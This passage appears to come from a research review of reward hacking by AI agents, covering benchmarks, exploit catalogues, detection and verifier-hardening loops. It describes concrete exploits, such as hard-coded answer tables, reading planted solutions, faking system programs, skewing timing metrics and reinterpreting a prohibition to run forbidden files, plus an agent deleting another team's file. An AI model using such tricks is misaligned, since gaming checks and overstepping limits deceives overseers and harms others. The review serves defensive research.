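This average of 8.1% represents only about five of 65 chains (13 models with five chains each). Assuming the chains are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 2.5% to 17%. With five chains, a single model's rate at a given length can only be a multiple of 20%. Thaman gives confidence intervals or significance tests for the benchmark's other main comparisons, but not for this one.

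Thaman attributes the jump to the content of the fifth step. In the first four steps, the agent can check its own output, for instance by counting rows or comparing a file with the required format. In the fifth, the grader uses something the agent can't see, such as a hidden part of the data. An agent that can't tell whether its honest work is good enough has more reason to take a shortcut. If this is right, the jump comes from one hidden check and may have nothing to do with the number of possible action sequences.

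The benchmark's specifications don't entirely fit this explanation. In the family about speeding up a program, the third and fourth steps already have hidden tests, so the jump should come earlier there. Yet Thaman reports it at length five in all four families. Thaman also built chains from much smaller tasks, such as validating dates or comparing version numbers, whose tests don't become hidden at the fifth step. These chains showed the same general trend at lower rates, averaging 2.3% at length five.

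The explanation is simple to test because the benchmark also includes each step as a separate task. If agents hack the fifth step just as often when they haven't done the first four, the length of the chain is not the cause. However, Thaman reports the rates for separate tasks by family, not by step.

A longer chain also gives an agent more chances to cheat. If agents cheated with the same probability at every step, a rate of 1.7% per step would lead to cheating in 6.5% of chains at length four, 8.1% at length five and 11% at length seven, a steady rise with no jump and no levelling off. But in 65 chains the difference between 6.5% and 8.1% is a single chain, so these data can't rule out a steady rise.

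Thaman's rates do provide evidence against the strongest version of the counting argument. Suppose agents are equally likely to use each available exploit, and 1% of single tasks end in a hack. Ten times as many exploits would raise the rate to about 10%, a hundred times as many to 63%, and a thousand times as many to almost 100%. If each added task multiplied the exploits by ten, a chain of four tasks would have a thousand times as many as a single task, and nearly every such chain would contain a hack. The measured rates are far lower, so either the exploits in this benchmark did not multiply that fast or agents hardly ever found the new ones.

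### When honest work gets harder

Thaman also made the steps harder without adding any. The hard versions have two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, stricter format rules and some deliberately awkward inputs. Successful honest attempts took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones.

Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, and the average doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had never cheated on the standard versions, cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started with the highest rate, went from 13.9% to 22.3%. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be statistically significant individually, but all 13 models are unlikely to have moved in the same direction by chance.

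According to Thaman, the same exploits were available in both versions. If so, the versions differed only in how much work an honest solution took. An agent that can copy an answer in two calls saves about ten calls on a typical standard task and about 21 on a hard one.

I would be more confident of this if the hard versions didn't also contain extra decoys.

Thaman's hardened environment removes decoys, along with other material, so that agents can't misuse them. This suggests that adding decoys may give agents more opportunities to cheat. The hard versions also have more hidden checks, so agents are less able to verify their own work. Thaman's statement that the exploits stayed the same describes the design and isn't a measured result.

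In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) controlled the exploits more tightly. They took 89 coding and command-line tasks from the existing benchmark Terminal Bench and gave each one a folder containing the reference solution and the tests. Monitoring software recorded every time an agent opened these files. Five models attempted all the tasks under five sets of instructions. To study difficulty, the researchers used the runs in which the prompt warned of a possible vulnerability and told the agent to avoid it, without saying what it was.

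Agents cheated more on the harder tasks, meaning those that took models longer on average. Every task had the same two planted exploits, so their number can't explain the difference. In one published record, Claude Opus 5 had to crack the password of a compressed archive and realised that its approach would take hours. It then opened the reference solution to find out which method to use, reasoning that this was different from looking up the answer.

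Average running time reflects both length and difficulty, and slow tasks differ from quick ones in many other ways. The timing of the hacks counts against the idea that longer runs lead to more hacking by giving agents more time to come across the folder. Half of the first hacks occurred in the first quarter of the run, and most in the first half. If agents were equally likely to open the folder at every step, the first hacks would be spread more evenly. Agents often seem to find the files while looking around at the start.

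The monitoring software detects only the planted exploits. If longer tasks also contain more accidental ones, Roth and colleagues would not have seen agents use them. Their result therefore shows that cheating can rise while the planted exploits stay the same, but it does not establish that the total number of exploits is constant.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, offers some support, noting that METR also found models cheating on harder tasks after behaving well on standard ones.

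### Larger programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures task length by program size. Agents had to build 30 pieces of software, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The researchers' own versions range from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code.

The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, and they used the results to improve their code. The researchers kept a second set of tests hidden, which combined the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in a single query. The measure of reward hacking is the gap

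Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

A program that passes all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, because the hidden tests check only what the written specification requires.

The gap was larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. On that trend, it would be about 50 points higher for the kernel than for the JSON parser. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. But code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

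The tasks differed in test density and programming language as well as code size. The smallest programs had an average of 53 visible tests and the largest had 54, but the largest were about nine times as long, so they had just over one test per thousand lines, compared with roughly ten for the smallest. Seven of the nine smallest tasks used Python, and none of the largest did.

Zhao and colleagues consider the shortage of tests part of the explanation. They argue that as a program grows, the connections between its parts multiply much faster than the tests of individual features. This is close to the argument from combinations of components, and the results are some of the best evidence for it. However, the researchers chose how many tests to show the agents, so the results show what happens when tests don't keep up with a program but don't establish that tests can't keep up.

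### Reward hacking or inability?

Some of the programs clearly cheated the tests. In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a compiler for the programming language C. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the answers. Its submission passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

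Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. In one database, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate reward hacking.

A programmer who tried honestly to build the database but wasn't good enough could produce the same gap. The designers would reject the program if they understood how it worked, so it arguably meets the definition of reward hacking used here. But the same is true of almost any program whose bugs escape its tests. For the counting argument, it matters whether the agent found an unintended way to earn the reward or failed to do all the work.

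The results for different models suggest that inability plays a large part in the gap between visible and hidden test scores. Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, but the more capable ones did better on the hidden tests, so their gaps were smaller.

An experiment with richer visible tests supports the same conclusion. If agents were only exploiting missing tests, showing them tests that combined several features should have closed the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the SQL database, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three of them. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. In those cases, the agents had much better information about what the designers wanted but still couldn't provide it.

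The researchers also tested a larger C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It has 186,000 lines, compared with 50,000 for the reference version, but its gap was only 14.5 points. The median gap for agents working alone on the same task was 55 points. The compiler's developers had used more than 900 test programs, all valid C, and nearly all its failures on the hidden tests involved invalid programs that it should have rejected. A large program can therefore have a fairly small gap if its tests are thorough, and one missing kind of test can account for most of the remaining gap.

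The gap can also understate failure. Some of the C compilers did not work at all, so they failed both sets of tests and had a gap of zero.

### More optimisation of the same task

A horizon can also grow because an agent spends longer optimising its work on the same task. In *SpecBench*, agents wrote a program, saw its score and revised it over many rounds. Further revision did not reliably close the gap, which widened in later rounds for Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The run that produced the lookup table had earlier produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

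An earlier version of the study, in an appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper, has a clearer comparison. Agents had to speed up 43 small programs that run on graphics processors. They could see how fast each program ran by itself, but not whether it sped up the training of a whole model, which the researchers measured separately. After ten rounds, the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that improved on the hidden one. After 100 rounds, the gap was 57.8 points.

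The tasks and their scoring did not change between round ten and round 100, so the same exploits were available throughout, and the agents only had more time to find them. The result supports the claim that optimisation will find exploits that designers missed, but not the claim that longer tasks contain more of them. It also overstates deliberate cheating, because a program may run faster in isolation without making any difference to a full training run.

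### Differences between models on the same tasks

Models given the same opportunities to cheat differ widely in how often they do. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and covers 20 models on the same 25 scenarios. The table shows the share of runs in which some of these models cheated. The Claude figures come from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and those for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

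| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, although every model faced the same scenarios. By comparison, Thaman's harder tasks doubled the average rate.

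Gray Swan also counts it as cheating when an agent crosses a boundary it should respect, even if it doesn't fool a verifier (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

Even the low rates could matter on long jobs. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. If a job contained 100 independent chances like those in the tests, an agent that cheated 0.8% of the time would cheat at least once in 55% of jobs, and one that cheated 4.1% of the time would in 98%. Real chances are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that doesn't cheat in one situation may well not cheat in similar ones.

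A model's rate of reward hacking also depends heavily on the benchmark. Roth and colleagues ran four models on two other benchmarks. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating. None cheated on more than 2% of tasks in EvilGenie, another programming benchmark. GLM-5.2 cheated more than the other three models when the researchers planted solutions, but less than them on ImpossibleBench. If short tasks came from one benchmark and long tasks from another, any difference in cheating would probably be due more to the benchmarks than to task length.

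Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of Roth and colleagues' tasks. A general warning reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the general warning (59.8%) than without one (47.7%), and still opened them in 16.3% of tasks when explicitly told not to. Some agents that received no warning may not have known the files were off limits. The researchers say a note in the folder indicated that agents shouldn't explore it, but the text they reproduce only describes the folder's contents.

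Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret because newer models differ in ability as well as in the length of the tasks they can do. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cheating can also distort the measurement of how long a task a model can handle. On the software tasks METR uses to measure this, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model tested with the same setup, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities.

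### An experiment that varies only length

None of these studies changes the length of a task while keeping the verifier and the difficulty of honest work the same. This is hard to do because adding steps normally adds work.

One solution would be to divide the same work into different numbers of steps. Suppose an agent has to classify 200 customer complaints by reading them. It receives them in five batches of 40 in one version and 50 batches of four in the other. The complaints, the final test and the planted exploits are identical, and the agent can check its work equally well in both versions. If agents cheat more often with 50 batches, the extra steps are probably responsible.

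The researchers could then keep the number of batches fixed and plant one exploit in some environments and ten in others. Roth and colleagues have released a script that adds their two exploits to any task in a common format and records their use, which provides much of what this experiment needs. If ten exploits produced hardly more cheating than one, a larger exploit space would be a poor explanation for the higher rates on long tasks. If they produced much more, researchers would still need to count the exploits in ordinary tasks to see whether longer tasks have more, which no existing study has done.

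The experiment would need about 550 runs of each version, compared with Thaman's 65 chains per length, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 8% at the usual significance level. At Thaman's estimate of $5 to $50 per run, that would cost $2,750 to $27,500 for each length tested.

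## Whether the known list of exploits is close to complete

Designers who work from a list of known causes may still fail to prevent an exploit, either because its cause isn't on the list or because the agent uses a listed cause in a way that existing fixes don't block. Several teams collected and sorted large numbers of exploits in 2026, and their work provides better evidence about the existing fixes than about missing causes.

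### A catalogue of 3,632 hacks

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks, with an added instruction to look for ways to pass each task without solving it as intended. More than 40,000 trials turned up 395 tasks that might be hackable. A further round with three leading models confirmed 331 of these, or 18% of the original total, and produced 3,632 successful hacks.

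They sorted the hacks into 11 categories. A hack can belong to more than one.

| Category | What the agent does | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | Passes the tests with work that contains no real logic | 2,243 |
| Output spoofing | Makes up the expected output without computing it | 1,071 |
| Constraint loophole | Meets the wording of a requirement but not its purpose | 849 |
| Structural extraction | Reads the verifier's code or the answers | 529 |
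| Binary hijacking | Replaces or alters system programs or standard code | 428 |
| Algorithmic simplification | Uses a trivial method that happens to pass | 339 |
| Mutable input tampering | Changes shared data by an indirect route | 322 |
| Keyword gaming | Adds unused code to satisfy a check that only scans the text | 312 |
| Metric spoofing | Manipulates timers, counters or scores | 236 |
| Security downgrading | Weakens security while reporting that it complied | 80 |
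| Deceptive rationalization | Presents an exploit as legitimate | 38 |

The largest category, hollow implementation, covers 62% of the hacks. It describes what is missing from the agent's work but not why the verifier accepted it, so two hacks in this category may need unrelated fixes. The structural extraction category is more useful to a designer because it identifies something to remove.

### Shared flaws and task-specific flaws

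Bercovich and colleagues write that these exploits are specific to each task rather than to the evaluation software, and are therefore harder to patch. This seems to contradict the BenchJack audit, in which a few benchmark-wide flaws exposed nearly all the hackable tasks. Both audits covered an 89-task version of the benchmark Terminal-Bench. BenchJack could pass nearly every task because the agent and the grader shared an environment, while Bercovich and colleagues confirmed hacks on only 14.

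The difference probably comes from how each team searched. BenchJack could read the benchmark's code, and its goal was the highest possible score across the whole benchmark, so flaws shared by every task were especially useful. The agents in the other audit could not see the verifier's code, and they attempted one task at a time, so an exploit that would also work on other tasks had no added benefit.

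The choice of benchmarks also matters. Of the 331 hackable tasks, 241 came from SETA, one of several collections in which each task has its own tests. In Wang and colleagues' BenchJack audit, by contrast, 5,030 of the 8,614 tasks belong to a single benchmark, NetArena, so one exploit there covers more than half of the total.

The two findings are compatible. If designers fixed the shared flaw in Terminal-Bench, they might still have to repair the 14 tasks separately.

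Several of the same researchers later focused more on what the exploits have in common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, report that similar patterns recur across tasks and benchmarks, such as reading answers from unguarded files and replacing system programs with fakes. They also describe several different exploits of a single task, which was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, some ran a dummy process that looked like the display software, and some replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected ones.

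All three hacks fake some sign of a working display, so they are arguably the same kind of exploit. But a verifier that checked whether the reporting program was genuine would stop only one of them.

### Do fixes carry over to other exploits?

Zhong and colleagues tested whether fixing the exploits found in one search also blocks exploits that other people found. They had AI agents attack a benchmark's verifiers and repair each weakness the attacks revealed. A stronger model then tried exploits that other teams had reported publicly.

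On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, the researchers tried 15 reported strategies. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 62% to zero. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, they tried eight strategies, and the share fell only from 50% to 39%.

Repairs probably worked better on KernelBench because its tasks share one verifier, so a repair made for one task could protect the others. For the task the team examined most closely, every defence in the final verifier came from work on other tasks. Each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests, so there are many more places to repair. The number of exploit kinds doesn't explain the difference, because Terminal-Bench faced the narrower set of attacks. All eight strategies used there were variations on hijacking the software or environment that the verifier depends on.

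In the final KernelBench test, the repaired verifier at first rejected every honest solution, so the team had to relax two of the defences. The attacks still failed afterwards.

### How many kinds there are depends on the labels

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) divides coding exploits much more finely. Its dataset, TRACE, uses 54 subcategories in ten categories, which form four broad families: exploiting the tests, degrading the quality of the solution, exploiting information in the context, and manipulating the environment the code runs in.

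Many of these distinctions make little difference to a designer. Six subcategories cover ways to target particular test cases, such as storing the expected outputs, recognising the test inputs, or handling only the extreme values that appear in the tests. Grading with new tests would defeat most of them. Other subcategories are hardly exploits, such as using error messages to work out a solution, which programmers do every day.

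By contrast, *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven datasets, including TRACE and *Terminal Wrench*, and sorts the exploits into six categories. It also draws some category boundaries differently. Deshpande and colleagues treat extending a test's time limit as a form of test modification, while Quan and colleagues count changes to timeout settings as exploitation of the environment.

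Similar behaviour can therefore be sorted into six, 11 or 54 kinds. None of these counts measures how much work designers have left. To measure that, they would need to count two exploits as one kind if the same fix would stop both.

On this test, some exploits that look familiar are new. KernelBench divides the running time of a reference program by the running time of the agent's program. A well-known exploit tampers with the clock so that the agent's program seems to take no time. One of Zhong and colleagues' agents instead made the reference program do useless extra work, so its own program appeared 93,862 times as fast as the reference. *Terminal Wrench* would classify both exploits as metric spoofing, but protecting the clock does not prevent the second, because the reference program really does take longer.

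### Estimating what is missing

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to software testing. One of these is the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation belongs to a species nobody has seen yet:

probability of a new species ≈ f₁ / n

The chance that the next exploit will be a new kind can be estimated by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of exploits collected. If a team has collected 200 exploits and 12 kinds appear only once, that chance is about 12/200, or 6%.

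The kinds seen only once matter because they show how often an exploit would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. Of the 200 exploits in the collection, 12 (6%) are the only example of their kind, so the other 199 would have included nothing like them.

If exploits arrive independently, a 6% chance that the next one is a new kind still means about a 95% chance (1 − 0.94^50) that the next 50 include at least one new kind. That 6% may also be spread across many rare kinds. Böhme estimates the number of unseen species with another formula, roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number that appear exactly twice. If six kinds appear twice, the estimate is 12 unseen kinds, each accounting for about 0.5% of exploits.

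Both estimates depend on the labels. The smallest category in *Terminal Wrench* contains 38 hacks, so no category appears only once and the Good–Turing estimate is zero. If the researchers instead took one hack from each of the 331 tasks and labelled it by its task, every label would appear once and the estimate would be 100%.

Neither answer helps designers much, because a new hack can fit an old category and still get past every existing fix, and task-level labels don't show when one fix works for many tasks. The estimate would be more informative if researchers labelled each exploit by the fix that stops it, but none of these collections is organised that way.

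*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) raises two objections to using such methods for software vulnerabilities. It is often unclear whether two crashes have the same underlying cause, and the samples aren't independent, although the statistics require them to be. Both problems also apply to exploits. The 3,632 hacks in *Terminal Wrench* come from repeated attempts by three models, averaging 11 hacks per task. Finding the same hack again on the same task makes the collection look more complete, but it provides no information about tasks that nobody has tried.

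### Discovery curves

A discovery curve shows how many species a search has found over time. If the curve flattens, the search may be close to finished. Böhme studied such a curve for a fuzzer, a program that tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The fuzzer ran for a week on a library that reads image files, and Böhme counted each distinct path through the library's code as a species.

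| Time | Inputs tried | Paths found | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input finds a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 97.9% |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | not given | not given | 99.7% |

The curve was almost flat after the first day, but the estimate at 24 hours was still too low. It implies a total of about 5,200 paths, and the fuzzer had found more than that by the end of the week. The estimate at 12 hours implies about 6,400, well above the final estimate of 5,408. These errors are modest, but conditions were nearly ideal, with millions of inputs and an automatic way of telling paths apart. Designers who collect a few hundred exploits and label them by hand should expect larger errors.

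Böhme also notes that the estimates cover only what the same fuzzer can reach. Even there, a search that builds on its own discoveries can suddenly speed up. Ten minutes into the run, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the library's statements. The extrapolation predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%.

Training also changes the agent that searches for exploits, so exploits collected beforehand by a red team or from last year's models may be a poor sample of what the agent will find later.

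*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the effect of better searchers mathematically. In the model, a simple fuzzer stops finding new vulnerabilities after a few months, while more creative searchers are still finding them ten years later. These results illustrate the problem but don't measure it, because they follow from the model's assumptions about how quickly each type of searcher runs out of new things to try.

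In Zhong and colleagues' experiment on KernelBench, agents that couldn't see the verifier's code ran out of new exploits after two to five rounds of attack and repair. When the same model could read the code, it kept finding new exploits for eight rounds in one version of the experiment and was still finding them after 14 in another. A team that had used only the first type of attacker would have stopped while there were still exploits to find.

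### The rising cost of each new discovery

Searching harder with the same method has diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years' worth of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 programs. With exponentially more machines, the fuzzers could cover the same code exponentially faster but reach new code only linearly faster. Finding new vulnerabilities also took much more computing than finding known ones again.

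Suppose one kind of exploit turns up in one attempt out of 10, another in one out of 100, another in one out of 1,000, and so on. Each additional kind takes about ten times as many attempts to find as the one before. A red team that made 100 times as many attempts could expect to find only about two more kinds, although it would see the common ones thousands of times.

A red team's method of searching could stop turning up many new kinds of exploit long before designers have found every exploit that matters. An agent in training may still find kinds that the red team missed, because it may make more attempts or plan better.

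### Are new kinds still appearing?

Zhong and colleagues write that new classes of exploit appear with every generation of models, but they don't count them. They mention an April 2026 report by the BenchJack team that described seven attack patterns across eight benchmarks. By May, the team's list had eight classes and covered ten benchmarks. The additional class might be a new kind of flaw or just the result of dividing up the old ones differently.

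It is hard to judge whether the list is complete, partly because researchers derive their lists from past cases and then use them to guide their searches, as the BenchJack team did. In TRACE, an extreme case, Deshpande and colleagues call their classification exhaustive, but they created the hacked sessions by giving a language model one of the subcategories and asking for a realistic example. People then checked the results against the same classification. A new kind of exploit was unlikely to appear in the data, so the fact that every example fits one of the 54 subcategories is no evidence that the list is complete.

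Someone also has to recognise an exploit before it can be added to a list. When Deshpande and colleagues asked language models to find the hacks in TRACE, the best model scored 63% on their measure of detection. Models identified altered tests fairly well, but did much worse on hacks that used leaked information or made poor code look impressive. Bercovich and colleagues used a language model to decide which successful runs were hacks. They checked some of its decisions by hand, but any hacks that the model wrongly classified as legitimate would be missing from their collection.

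Quan and colleagues found that detectors didn't always transfer to unfamiliar data. They trained a detector on five of six sources and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each source. They measured how often the detector rated a randomly chosen hack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response, so guessing would score 50%. Training improved the score on five sources but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the sixth. The sources differ in format as well as in exploits, so unfamiliar exploits may not be the only reason for the drop.

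Some methods can detect exploits without a list of known ones. *Is it Thinking or Cheating?* describes one that interrupts a model's reasoning at different points and checks whether the model can already give an answer that passes. A model that is using a shortcut can usually do this early. The researchers report that the method can reveal previously unknown loopholes. But it relies on cheating being easier than doing the task honestly, so it could miss exploits that take just as much reasoning.

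### Planted exploits and unfamiliar exploits

When designers plant exploits in a benchmark, they know exactly what to monitor, so they avoid the problem of recognizing exploits. But these benchmarks can't show how many other exploits a task contains, so Roth and colleagues describe their cheating rates as lower bounds.

Their records do show how an agent can get around a rule written for a known exploit. In one run, the prompt told the model GLM-5.2 not to read the contents of the folder with the planted files. The model ran the solution and test scripts in that folder, reasoning that the instruction only prohibited reading them. The designers had anticipated this kind of exploit in this folder, but their rule didn't cover running the files.

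The AI research group EleutherAI tested whether models that have learned some kinds of exploit will also use others. *Investigating reward hacking* describes the group's set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier checks whether the code really works. The researchers trained models on 371 examples of 13 kinds, then tested them on the other 13.

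When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the unfamiliar ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. Designers therefore can't assume that an agent will cheat only in ways its training rewarded. How far cheating extends to unfamiliar exploits seems to depend heavily on the model.

The training mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked to look, though in a few cases a model found a kind of exploit only after training on other kinds. The test was also easier than finding an exploit from scratch, because the researchers had put clues to each exploit in the problem descriptions. The 13 kinds were absent from the models' training examples, but the researchers had thought of all of them and built a verifier for each.

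## Whether red-teaming and environment review can keep pace

Designers can tolerate an incomplete list of exploits if they block the important ones before agents earn much reward from them. In 2026, several teams tried to do this on real environments and measured how much reward agents could still get by cheating.

### Long tasks on which no known bypass paid

The most encouraging result on very long tasks comes from the 20 software projects in *SWE-Marathon*. Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each project, or 1,300 runs in total. With help from a language model, they read the record of each run and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 meant the agent had taken at least one exploit-like action, such as probing the verifier, while 0.85 meant its submitted work contained a deliberate bypass.

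Agents attempted an exploit in 179 runs (13.8%) and submitted a bypass in 132 (10.2%). None of the 132 earned a reward.

Before the projects were released, reviewers checked each proposal, ran leading agents on it (usually three times) and read the logs for unintended shortcuts. They also told agents to cheat, and patched 12 exploits found this way. Some projects also blocked internet access, but that alone would have achieved little, because in every exploit-like run the agent attacked something on its own machine.

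Twelve patches, together with general defences such as hidden tests, were enough to block every bypass the audit identified, even though, according to the counting argument, projects this long should contain far more exploits than anyone could find in advance.

The audit could identify only bypasses that left traces. An agent that fitted its program to the visible tests might leave none, and if it passed, the audit would count the run as an honest success. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. They call their defences "tripwires", meant to make obvious shortcuts take at least as much effort as honest work.

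A reward of zero doesn't prove that a tripwire worked, either. The audit labels every submitted bypass that earned nothing as "detected", even if it failed for a reason unrelated to the tripwire. That may have happened fairly often, because no combination of model and software passed more than 30% of its runs, and many of the projects require every test to pass.

The sample is also small by the standards of training. If 2% of bypasses worked, 132 independent attempts would still produce no successes about 7% of the time. Each project was used in only 65 runs, and nothing an agent did in one run affected the next. Training would involve more runs, and what an agent did in one would affect later ones.

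Finally, 11 people wrote these 20 projects. A developer with thousands of training environments would struggle to give each one the same attention.

### Patching environments that already exist

Most designers start with environments that weren't built to resist attack. After auditing ten benchmarks with BenchJack, Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the flaws. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked the patched versions. The share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

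The team kept attacking and patching those four benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). After three rounds, BenchJack could no longer hack any task in WebArena or OSWorld, and it could hack fewer than 10% of tasks in the other two. Wang and colleagues summarise this as a fall from near 100% to under 10% on benchmarks without fatal design flaws. They chose the four partly because the first patches had worked on them, so the result is weak evidence about the average benchmark. The team argues that the other six have design flaws, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process, that patching the code can't fix.

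Even on the four successes, a hack rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits. The later history of SWE-bench Pro suggests how much another search might find. Its maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version and repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the remaining 642 tasks, once without seeing the tests and once with them, and it hacked 23 of the 100.

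One of these submissions was supposed to rewrite database queries in general but contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two inputs the tests tried. These hacks exploit tests that cover too few cases, whereas BenchJack tends to exploit flaws that affect a whole benchmark. If the sample is representative, an attacker with two tries would still succeed on about 150 tasks in the repaired version.

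### Loops that attack and repair

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes a way to automate both the redesign and the patching. The system first moves grading into a separate sandbox, which deals with the kind of flaw BenchJack's patches couldn't fix. A hacker agent then reads the verifier's code and looks for a way to earn the reward without doing the task, and a fixer agent patches whatever the hacker exploited.

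The system accepts a patch only if a reviewer confirms that it hasn't weakened the tests or changed the task, known honest solutions still pass, and a new agent solves the task without seeing a solution. The hacker then attacks the patched version, and the loop repeats.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, hardened 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Stronger models then attacked the hardened tasks. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

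| Opus 5's task | Original | After separating the grader | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack, with no hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Hack, with published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Hack, after reading the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solve honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation accounts for most of the improvement against published exploits, but it barely slowed an attacker that could read the verifier. The loop helped more against that attacker, whose success rate fell at every checkpoint measured, but nearly two in three attacks still worked at the end. Although agents in training normally can't read the verifier, they can learn something about it from their rewards, so the 12.1% may be too optimistic for a long training run.

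The researchers also tried a single round of repair, in which the fixer received up to 15 successful attacks on the separated environment and patched them all at once. Opus 5 then exploited the environment in 24.5% of attempts without hints, twice the rate after the full loop. When the researchers skipped the checks on patches, the figure fell to 18.6%, but Opus 5 could also solve fewer tasks honestly (83.0%). Repeated searches evidently find exploits that a large batch of early attacks misses.

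An earlier version of the loop had similar success against stronger attackers. After Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to harden KernelBench, the attackers' success rate without hints fell from 76% to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 39% to 17%.

Designers can therefore use today's models to prepare environments for somewhat stronger ones, but neither study tried this on very long tasks. Desai and colleagues note that top agents finish most Terminal-Bench tasks within an hour.

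### Repairs that only seem to work

A hardening system can also report repairs that it hasn't made. In June 2026 Rajan published an audit of tasks used to train coding agents, along with an automatic method that appeared to repair 9 of 11 flawed tasks. That count relied on a language model's judgment of whether each new test would block the exploit. In a later version, published in November, Rajan ran the tests instead.

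A useful new test must accept the task's reference fix, which is known to be correct, and reject the exploit. Of 105 generated tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the reference fix, so they would have penalised honest work. In the run that allows the fairest comparison, the judge rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as now secure, but running the tests confirmed this for only one.

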